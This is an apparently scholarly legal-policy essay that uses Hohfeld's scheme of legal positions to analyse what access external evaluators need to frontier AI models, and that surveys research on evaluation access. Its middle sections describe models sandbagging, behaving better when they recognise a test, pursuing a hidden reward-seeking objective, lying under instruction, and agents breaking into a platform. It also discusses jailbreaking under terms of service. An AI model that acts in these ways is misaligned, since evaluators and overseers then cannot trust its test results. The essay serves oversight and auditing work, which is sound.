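# Which legal entitlements external evaluators need against frontier AI developers: a Hohfeldian analysis

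## Hohfeld's eight legal positions and the parties to an AI evaluation

The sentence "the evaluator has a right to test the model" can describe at least four legal situations. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and an external evaluator is any outside person or body that tests such a model or checks its developer's safety claims. The evaluator can reach the model only through the developer, unless the developer has published it for download, so people who want outside scrutiny of AI often ask for "a right of access". That phrase doesn't specify what the developer would have to do.

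Someone who says that an evaluator has a "right" to test a model may mean only that the test breaks no law or promise. They may also mean that the developer must supply the model, or that the evaluator can create that duty by requesting access, so that a previously lawful refusal becomes unlawful. Or they may mean that the developer cannot withdraw access the evaluator already has. An evaluator can have one of these entitlements without another. For example, an evaluator who merely has permission to test has no legal complaint if the developer closes her account. Even if the developer owes her access today, it may be able to lawfully end the arrangement next month.

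### The eight positions

Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American law professor, developed the standard way to distinguish such meanings. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he complained that judges and scholars used "right" indiscriminately for four different things and drew conclusions about one from premises about another. A second article, *Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1917), dealt with rights over things, such as the ownership of land. The *Introduction* to *Wesley Hohfeld A Century Later* (Balganesh, Sichelman and Smith, 2022) explains that Hohfeld broke these rights up into many similar relations, each between the owner and one other person. It also notes that legal scholars have praised the scheme far more than they have used it.

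The table lists each entitlement with its correlative, which is the position the other party then occupies, and its opposite. Kramer (2025), in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights*, uses "entitlement" for all four favourable positions.

| Evaluator's entitlement | Developer's correlative position | Opposite of the entitlement | Meaning of "a right to test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | No-right | The developer must supply the model |
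| Privilege | No-right | Duty | Nothing forbids the test |
| Power | Liability | Disability | The evaluator can create a duty to supply the model by asking |
| Immunity | Disability | Liability | The developer cannot withdraw access |

Let x and y be two parties, φ an act, and R a legal position that somebody holds. The definitions are then short:

- Claim(x, y, φ) holds exactly when Duty(y, x, φ) does: x has a claim that y do φ when y owes x a duty to do φ.
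- Privilege(x, y, φ) holds exactly when Duty(x, y, not-φ) does not: x has no duty to y to refrain from φ.
- Power(x, y, R) holds exactly when x can change y's position R by a voluntary act. Seen from y's side, the same relation is Liability(y, x, R).
- Immunity(x, y, R) holds exactly when Power(y, x, R) does not: y has no power over x's position R. Seen from y's side, this is Disability(y, x, R).

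A claim and its corresponding duty are the same relation, described from each party's side. In Kramer's example, John has a claim that Mary pay him £100 if and only if Mary owes John a duty to pay him £100. A duty not to run a certain test and the privilege of running it are opposites, so an evaluator always has exactly one of the two with respect to a given developer.

In Hohfeld's vocabulary, "liability" means exposure to a change in one's legal position, which need not involve damages or even be unwelcome. "Privilege" implies neither special favour nor freedom to do as one likes. An evaluator who has contracted with the developer to run a test has both the privilege of running it and a duty to run it, but she lacks the separate privilege of not running it. Cullison (1967), in *A Review of Hohfeld's Fundamental Legal Concepts*, thought "privilege" was the most commonly misunderstood term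 in the scheme because readers kept merging these two privileges.

### Permissions, requests and licences

Hohfeld showed how little protection a bare privilege gives with an example borrowed from another jurist, John Chipman Gray. The owners of a shrimp salad tell X that he may eat it if he can, but they do not agree to leave him alone while he tries. X violates no one's rights if he eats the salad, and no one violates his if an owner holds the dish so tightly that he gets nothing. A developer can put researchers in the same position by letting anyone with an account probe its model while keeping its freedom to close any account. A researcher then wrongs no one by completing her tests, but the developer does not wrong her if it shuts her out halfway through.

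Privilege(evaluator, developer, test) means only that the evaluator has no duty to the developer not to run the test. It places no duty on the developer, so any duty to supply the model or not to obstruct the test must have a separate source. Hohfeld pointed out that Lord Lindley, an English judge, missed this distinction in *Quinn v. Leathem* (1901). Lindley began with a person's liberty to deal with others, renamed it a right, and concluded that everyone else had a general duty not to prevent its exercise. Hohfeld did not rule out such a duty, but he thought it had to be argued for on grounds of justice and policy.

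The gap does little harm in everyday life. *Legal Rights* (Herstein 2023) describes a "protective perimeter" of other laws around most liberties. No one has a specific claim to walk down a public street, for example, but the laws against assault and false imprisonment keep others from stopping people who do. An evaluator has much less of this protection, because the developer can stop most tests by changing a setting on its own system, which is neither assault nor theft.

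A request for access, like permission to test, doesn't oblige a developer to provide its model unless some rule gives the request legal force. Anyone may ask for a copy of the model, and the developer may ignore them. Privilege(evaluator, developer, ask) means only that the evaluator wrongs nobody by asking. If the evaluator has a power, the request itself changes what the developer must do. In Hohfeld's example, a traveller who applies properly to an innkeeper and offers payment imposes on him a duty to take the traveller in. Until then, the innkeeper has only a liability to have that duty created. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), a ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck likewise creates his duty to do so and cancels his privilege of leaving it dirty. An evaluator with a power to demand access would replace the developer's privilege of withholding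 the model with a duty to hand it over. This power doesn't come from the wording of the request, so a letter that creates a duty when sent by an official with statutory authority may create none when sent by a university laboratory.

The innkeeper can avoid having to accept guests only by closing the inn. A law that let evaluators demand access only to models on public sale would leave developers a similar option, since a company could keep its strongest model for internal use.

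A revocable licence to test gives the evaluator both a privilege and a liability. While the licence lasts, the evaluator has no duty to refrain from testing. But the developer has the power to restore that duty by revoking its consent, and repeating a previously permitted test may then be a breach. Hohfeld himself used "licence" only for the facts that create a privilege, such as the developer's written consent, and warned against confusing those facts with the privilege itself.

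The same weakness can make a claim worthless. Kramer gives the example of Melanie's claim not to be punched by Luke. If Luke could extinguish that claim by clenching his fist and swinging, it would amount to nothing, because the act that should violate the claim would abolish it first. So a claim needs at least some immunity behind it. A contract under which the developer "shall provide access unless it decides otherwise" gives the evaluator no claim, whatever the clause is called. Requiring thirty days' notice is an improvement, because for those thirty days the developer cannot end its duty by refusing to perform it.

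Contracts are likely to produce a position in between. Hohfeld pointed out that a landowner who has promised Y never to sell to Z still has the power to sell to Z. The sale is valid, but the landowner has broken his promise. A developer that has promised six months of access may likewise have the power to terminate in the second month and a duty not to use it. If it terminates anyway, the termination takes effect, and the evaluator can sue for damages but cannot find out whether the model is safe. If the evaluator has an immunity instead, the notice of termination has no legal effect and the developer's duty to supply the model continues. Christopher Langdell, an older jurist, held that an irrevocable offer was legally impossible, so a party whose option to buy was revoked could only claim damages. Hohfeld answered that a binding option gives its holder a power that the other side cannot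 extinguish, and that courts already reached this result under other names.

Even an immunity does not ensure that a server keeps running. Kramer stresses that a legal duty makes an act wrongful without physically preventing it. Enforcement mostly comes after the act.

### To whom the developer owes its duties

A law can oblige a developer to do something that evaluators badly want without giving them a claim. Kramer imagines a country where prosperous adults must pay each living parent $5,000 a year, and where every adult must report his parents to a surveillance agency if they grumble about the government. Both duties concern the parents, but he owes them only the money. He owes the reports to the agency, and no parent has a claim to be informed upon. The same can be true of a report that people would welcome. If a statute requires a developer to tell a regulator about dangerous incidents,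 the developer owes that report to the state, and that duty gives no claim to an evaluator who could make good use of the report. The evaluator is somewhat like the husband in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who has no right that the lottery pay out on his wife's ticket, though he would gain a great deal if it did.

Cullison read Hohfeld even more strictly. On his account, A owes B a duty only if positive law would make A civilly liable to B for breaching it. Each duty also holds between two specific parties, so a developer that must give ten evaluators access has ten duties. If one evaluator agrees to drop the matter, the developer still has its duties to the other nine.

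Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the holder of a claim, and their disagreement bears on laws about access. According to Kramer's version of the interest theory, X holds a claim when X is the kind of being that can hold claims and the corresponding duty inherently protects some aspect of X's situation that is typically beneficial, on balance, for a being like X. "Inherently" means that nobody can fulfil the duty without affecting X's situation in that way. According to the will theory, X holds the claim when X is "competent and authorized to control the existence and enforcement of that duty". H. L. A. Hart, the theory's best-known modern defender, divided this control into three stages. Before any breach, the holder can keep the duty alive or cancel it. After a breach, she can pursue enforcement or let the matter drop. After a judgment, she can insist on the remedy or waive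 it.

Suppose a statute requires a developer to open its model to a named university laboratory, and only a regulator can take the developer to court. An interest theorist will probably say that the laboratory holds a claim, because the developer cannot comply without giving the laboratory something laboratories typically benefit from. A will theorist will say that it does not, because the laboratory has no control over the developer's duty. If the statute instead required the developer to hire an auditor of its own choosing, even the interest theorist should deny that any particular auditor has a claim to be let in, since the developer could comply without dealing with that auditor.

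Kramer defends the interest theory and raises strong objections to its rival, the will theory. Workers cannot waive the minimum wage, because if some could, employers would press the rest to do the same. The will theorist must therefore deny that workers have a claim to it. An access law might need the same protection if developers could otherwise make evaluators sign away their access as a condition of future work. Kramer admits that these objections beg the question against anyone who already accepts the will theory. The interest theory, for its part, has difficulty explaining rights that people hold because of their role. The law lets a journalist refuse to name her sources mainly to serve the public's interest in an independent press, rather than her own interest. Evaluators are in a similar position. Kramer's version can account for these rights because it depends on what a duty does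 for the right-holder, not on why the law imposed it.

The choice between the interest theory and the will theory matters less to an evaluator than the facts that divide the theorists. The interest theory fits how lawyers talk about protections that nobody can waive. The will theory focuses on whether an evaluator can go to court herself or must wait for an official to act, which is what she will want to know first when access fails.

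### Statutory immunities and public promises

When a statute grants "immunity" for conduct in good faith, it often creates what Hohfeld would call a privilege. He treated the libel defence of privileged communication this way, since in the right circumstances the speaker has no duty to refrain from the statement. A rule that good-faith testing of a model breaks no law would also create a privilege. Herstein, however, classes judges' protection from civil liability and witnesses' protection from defamation suits as immunities. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a legislature may make an act lawful, or may leave it unlawful and remove the injured party's power to obtain a judgment. Either kind of protection would spare a researcher a lawsuit, but it would not stop the developer from closing her account. Preventing that would take an immunity against withdrawal or a claim against interference.

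Courts sometimes give weight to the exact word used. Hohfeld cites *Phoenix Insurance Co. v. Tennessee* (1895), in which a company's charter granted it the "rights" and "privileges" of an older company but omitted the word "immunities", which an earlier grant had included. The United States Supreme Court thought the omission meaningful because "immunity" was the more accurate word for a tax exemption.

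A developer may also announce that it will let outsiders test its models before release. Someone who makes a promise exercises a power, because the promise gives the other party a claim to performance. But that claim may be only moral. As Cullison emphasises, Hohfeld's duties come from positive law. If no rule of law would hold the developer liable for breaking its word, it has no duty in Hohfeld's sense, though it may still have done wrong. Even the moral claim can be hard to assign to anyone, since a pledge to the world at large names no promisee. On the usual view, the rich have a moral duty to give to charity, but no particular charity can demand the money. An evaluator whom the developer never mentioned may be in much the same position.

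### The parties and five questions

Independent researchers study a model with no agreement beyond the terms every user accepts. Unless a statute gives them more, they have privileges at most. Contracted evaluators work under an agreement with the developer, which can give them claims and usually also imposes duties, such as confidentiality. Some are embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Auditors check a developer's conduct or statements against a standard and report a conclusion. A developer may hire an auditor by choice or because a statute requires it. Several American bills would have the government license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to do this work.

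Government testing institutes are public bodies with the technical staff to examine models. A public body has only the powers that the law gives it, so an institute without a statutory power to order a developer to cooperate needs the developer's consent, just as a private laboratory does. Regulators do hold statutory powers, but they may not have people who can run the tests. One way to combine legal powers with technical skill is for a regulator to appoint an outside evaluator. Hohfeld compared the powers of public officers to those of agents, and on that model the evaluator has her power only because the regulator appointed her.

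Five questions determine what entitlement any of these parties has: who holds it, whom it is held against, what it covers, who can end it, and what follows a breach. Herstein's account of a right includes the first three as the holder, the party on the other side, and the content of the relation between them. The content needs particular attention with AI models because access can mean anything from typing questions into a public website to inspecting the model's internal workings. Asking who can end the entitlement helps identify powers and immunities that the word "right" tends to obscure.

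Breach works differently for each kind of entitlement. A developer that ignores a claim has broken a duty, and somebody may be able to sue or fine it. Where an evaluator has a power, her request creates a duty, which the developer breaks by refusing. A developer's attempt to override an immunity has no legal effect. Nobody can breach a bare privilege, because it imposes no duty on anyone. An independent researcher with an ordinary account has only a bare privilege, so a developer that shuts her out breaches nothing unless she can point to some further rule or promise that it broke.

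## What evaluators must see, and what each kind of access reveals

Evaluators ask for many things, from a model's written answers to the minutes of the meeting where the company decided to release the model. The access an evaluator needs depends on the question she wants to answer, and for some questions deeper access adds almost nothing.

### The model and its internals

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the input tokens into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. The weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine how each layer transforms its input. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. It converts these scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according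 to them. It then adds that token to the input and repeats the process.

Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing only the text that comes out. This can be enough to prove that a model is dangerous, since one working cyberattack shows that it can write one. The model's failures are harder to interpret. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that no amount of sampling covers the space of possible inputs, so the results depend on how skilfully the tester prompts. If the tester has only the public product, the developer's filters may also hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few results for a statistical conclusion.

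Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, remove part of this difficulty. For an input x and a reply y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the log-probability of the whole reply is a sum:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If a model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only sample its replies needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If she can also see log-probabilities, she can write the reply herself and calculate its probability in a single pass. But she has to think of the reply first, and the calculation covers only that exact wording.

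With access to activations, evaluators can train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to estimate, for example, whether the model is lying. White-box access usually also includes gradients, which measure how the output would change if an internal number changed slightly, and fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Evaluators don't need a copy of the weights for any of this, because the developer can run their experiments on its own servers. "Access to the weights" may therefore mean a duty to hand over a file or a duty to run someone else's experiments, and a developer worried about theft will resist handing over the file much more strongly.

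The chain of thought and a helpful-only version of the model are also technically simple to provide. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. It can help a tester tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing or deliberately underperforming. A helpful-only model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors to have such models because they indicate how bad things could get if the safeguards failed.

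### Records, staff and time

Evaluators' other requests concern the company. A breakdown of the training data suggests what a model may have learned, for example by showing how much material on dangerous biology got past the filters. Monitoring logs record what the model did in use and what the safeguards caught. Internal documents include test reports, release checklists and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Records of computing use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Staff interviews help where the documents lack detail, and they are one of the few ways to learn that people don't follow a written policy.

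Other kinds of access are less useful when evaluators have little time. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, and that three weeks or less is usually too little time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model act as an agent, or rerun tests that failed. Reruns also add computing costs.

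### Testing capabilities before release

A capability test is meant to measure the most a model can do. If the model fails a dangerous task, the evaluator has to work out whether it lacked the ability, refused, or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Using a helpful-only version of the model removes most refusals. Fine-tuning the model and reading its chain of thought help the evaluator detect sandbagging. The evaluator also needs to know what tools and instructions the released product will have, but doesn't need most of the company's internal records.

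Charnock and colleagues sort these needs into three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; versions saved during training; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Instructions and tools given to the model; topics in the training data; the company's statements about its own tests; how its safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
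| AL2 | Fine-tuning; control over sampling; log-probabilities; responses of the safety filters | Detailed test methods; deployment settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data; full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

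They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the results. In January 2026, they thought developers could clearly provide AL2. Relying only on public information, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Their evidence that these methods uncover more comes mainly from models that anyone can download.

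### Assessing alignment

An alignment assessment examines what a model tends to do, especially whether it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The main obstacle is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that, for this reason, black-box testing can no longer support confident conclusions.

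Apollo, which tests models for deception, had already measured the effect in a project with OpenAI by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which the model speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An ordinary user cannot run this experiment, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

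An evaluator who can read a model's chain of thought but not its activations will miss any evaluation awareness that the model doesn't write down. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which found written signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8 per cent and unwritten signs, inferred from activations, at 6.5 per cent.

Apollo therefore asks for at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, and activations. Some developers can use a technique called steering to suppress a model's internal representation of being in a test, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same control wherever the developer uses it. It also proposes a general rule that outside evaluators receive access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

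The o3 experiment is good evidence that a model's belief about whether it is being tested changes its behaviour. The case for access to activations is weaker. Nobody can check directly whether a model was "aware" of a test it never mentioned, so the 6.5 per cent figure depends on Anthropic's tools reading the activations correctly. Apollo would also be among the first to receive the access it recommends.

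### Investigating incidents

After an incident, the investigator has to find out why it happened. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action does not by itself establish misalignment, since researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. For example, an agent that deletes a file may have misunderstood its instructions.

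The related paper *Model Incrimination* describes a two-step procedure for finding out why a model behaved badly, and applies it to six artificial environments. The investigator first reads the chain of thought for hypotheses about the cause, then changes the environment and reruns the model to see whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. The second step is needed because a chain of thought does not always reflect what drove the behaviour. A transcript is enough only for the first step, while the second requires a working copy of the same model.

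Public incident reports often lack even the transcript. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that existing reporting processes leave out chains of thought and browsing histories, which may be sensitive.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a proposal in July 2026 called *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the proposal would have investigators first establish which models took part in an incident, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar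 behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

For this METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts or rebuild the environments
- interview staff
- use a language model to search the training data for similar incidents

The most thorough investigations would add ablations, in which the developer trains a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts quickly.

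The list of access types closely follows the questions evaluators need to answer. They need access to the model to test hypotheses about its motives, and to the training data to trace those motives to their source. METR could not query the main model involved when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

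### Auditing compliance

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a law, or its own policy, requires. Model tests cover only a small part of this. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from accurate findings about what she examined. A public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use a more capable internal model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. The company may also change a model's filters and tools the week after she tests it.

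The four AI Assurance Levels describe how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion about a company. They are easily confused with AL1 to AL3, which describe the access an evaluator receives.

| Level | Duration and access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, chain of thought, logits, some internal information | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards or documents | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
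| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, training data and relevant communications | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
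| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They estimate the costs with "very high uncertainty". The levels are a proposal, and nobody has tested whether audits at one level catch more than audits at another.

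Outside reviews of companies' safety claims already show the difference between these levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". An auditor who has only such a report can find a bad argument but has to take the facts on trust. METR, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive further data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviews covered different risks, so comparing them cannot show how much the extra data changed the verdict.

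### Experiments that vary access

Experiments can compare auditors with different access more directly. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automated graders used in training would reward, even where users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with its weights and training data all uncovered the objective, using behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and a tool that breaks activations down into interpretable features. The team limited to ordinary API access failed, as Goyal, Cen and Ho recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

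This result supports deeper access for alignment work, but only one team had API access alone, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams received both weights and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Goyal and colleagues designed their own experiments to separate such factors. They simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives information from the audited model and returns a verdict. They varied the depth of access to the model, the number of queries, and the number of parameters in the probe, which they call compute. They trained probes at each combination of the three, 64 times over. If two combinations give equally good audits, an auditor can substitute one resource for another.

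**Fairness.** Here the probe estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups. For a classifier f and groups A = 0 and A = 1, the gap is

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

which is the difference between the average predictions for each group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and measured the average error of the probe's estimates. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is a fact about outputs, and an auditor who sees enough outputs can calculate it.

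**Manipulation.** The second task tested whether the probe could tell a dishonest developer's manipulated responses from honest ones. When an auditor sends input x, the dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the response reverses the prediction but looks equally confident. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

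When the auditor saw only predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. On average, access to the logit raised it by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. With access beyond predictions, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

For the third task, detecting lies, they used four downloadable language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies came from conversations in which hidden instructions told the model to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

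| What the auditor had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as much data did not quite make up for one missing layer, but results varied by model. For Mistral, extra data could replace the hidden layers. With only the text of the replies, scores ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, so an access rule calibrated on one model could be wrong for another.

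The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For lies in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to chance, at 0.49 and 0.47. More training data often made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie, which other lies may not contain.

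These results apply unevenly to frontier systems. The small classifiers take five numbers as input and have fewer than a thousand parameters. They are useful because researchers can make thousands of them and know the right answer for each. They also establish the principle that a bare yes or no does not reveal which input produced it. A language model's reply contains much more information and usually reveals something about the question, so auditors of chatbots should not expect to be limited to exactly 0.50.

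The downloadable models are closer to frontier models, and anyone can inspect their internals. But they lied because someone told them to, whereas an evaluator of a frontier model is looking for deception that nobody asked for, which is more like the unfamiliar lies on which the probes failed. This weakens Apollo's case for access to activations but doesn't refute it, since the hidden layers still helped on some unfamiliar lies and better detectors may generalise further. The finding that compute mattered little for lie detection concerns only the size of a tiny probe. Evaluators still need computing power, because testing an AI agent may require thousands of long runs.

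### From useful information to an enforceable claim

This evidence does not yet show that evaluators need a legal claim to any particular kind of access, because one kind may improve an assessment when another that is easier to provide would improve it as much. A fairness auditor who asks for activations, for example, should probably ask for more queries instead. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one aspect of access can replace another. Their example is backdoors, hidden triggers that are very hard to find from outside even with full information about the training data. Goyal and colleagues found that substitution sometimes works. Both can be right because they considered different tasks. A law that granted the same access for every task would give some evaluators too much and others too little.

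A developer may willingly provide an item even when nothing can replace it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, in a pilot exercise. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. An enforceable claim to the same material would have added little to this exercise unless one of the companies had stopped cooperating.

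A claim matters when the developer would rather refuse access, and a developer has most reason to refuse when it expects embarrassing findings. In the manipulation experiment, the auditor was helpless as long as the developer controlled everything she saw. The argument for a claim is therefore strongest for evidence that loses its value if the developer selects it, such as complete incident transcripts, monitoring logs and records of all large training runs. The argument is weaker for log-probabilities or fine-tuning, where a developer may hesitate mainly over cost and security, although a developer that suspects its model has a dangerous ability also has a motive to refuse fine-tuning.

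A claim may also be the wrong kind of entitlement. An investigator often learns from the first transcript which training run she needs to examine, so a claim to a fixed list of items would not be enough. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would give auditors authority to examine any area of concern. In Hohfeld's terms, this authority is a power, because the auditor's request creates a duty for the developer. To speak in an interview, an employee bound by a confidentiality agreement needs a privilege, which the company can grant by releasing her from her duty of confidentiality. An ablation requires more than disclosure, since the developer would have to train a model that it would not otherwise have trained.

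The experiments also don't show who should hold the entitlement. If a regulator had a claim to the logs and passed them to an evaluator without one, the evaluator would learn as much as if it held the claim itself.

Apollo's parity rule avoids some of these difficulties. It ties the developer's duty to what its own staff used, which changes as methods improve, and it makes the developer justify any exception. But a company that never examined its model's activations would owe outsiders no access to them, so a company that wanted to keep outsiders away from the internals would have a reason not to examine them itself.

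## Permission to test: public access, terms of service and safe harbours

Anyone can start testing a released model by opening an account, but researchers lack even a bare privilege to run many safety tests. The terms of service they accept usually forbid jailbreaking, which means bypassing a model's safeguards so that it produces what it should refuse. Researchers therefore have to break their agreement with the company to find out whether the safeguards work.

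### How a researcher loses permission

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others ruled out many standard methods of safety research. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still forbids users to bypass guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The user therefore has a duty not to jailbreak, and Anthropic has the power to replace that duty with a privilege by consenting. Training an AI model on Claude's outputs also requires prior authorization. On its face, this requirement covers an evaluator who wants to train a small lie detector on Claude's replies, as Goyal and colleagues did with replies from other models.

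A newer Anthropic clause forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" (Kimmins, *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, October 2026). The word "needless" probably leaves room for alignment tests that deliberately put a model under pressure, but Anthropic decides how to apply it.

A company can also close the researcher's account. Anthropic reserves the power to throttle, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation, even if it has not established one. It also bars banned users from returning through another account. A researcher who loses her account over one test therefore can no longer run the tests that the terms permit.

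Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. The one case they describe is that of Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper. He showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees. The paper withholds most other details to protect the researchers involved, and it acknowledges that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. This evidence shows that suspensions happen, but not how often.

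The threat of suspension may matter more than actual suspensions. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they waited for others to go first, chose milder tests, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. These accounts came from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they leave out anyone who gave up.

### Liability under two American statutes

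The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 allows civil suits, and some criminal charges, against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Using permitted access for an improper purpose is not enough. A jailbreak typed into an ordinary account is hard to fit within that definition, although a company could argue that text its model should withhold is off limits. A banned researcher who returns under another name faces more legal risk.

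Companies have already made such accusations. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Act. The policy sets out how prosecutors will use their power, but it doesn't cancel anyone's duty under the statute or stop a company from suing. It was written for research into security flaws, so it's unclear whether it covers studies of bias or dangerous advice.

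Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for one covering research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including bias and harmful outputs. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these requests, supported an exemption, but the Librarian of Congress refused it on the recommendation of Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights.

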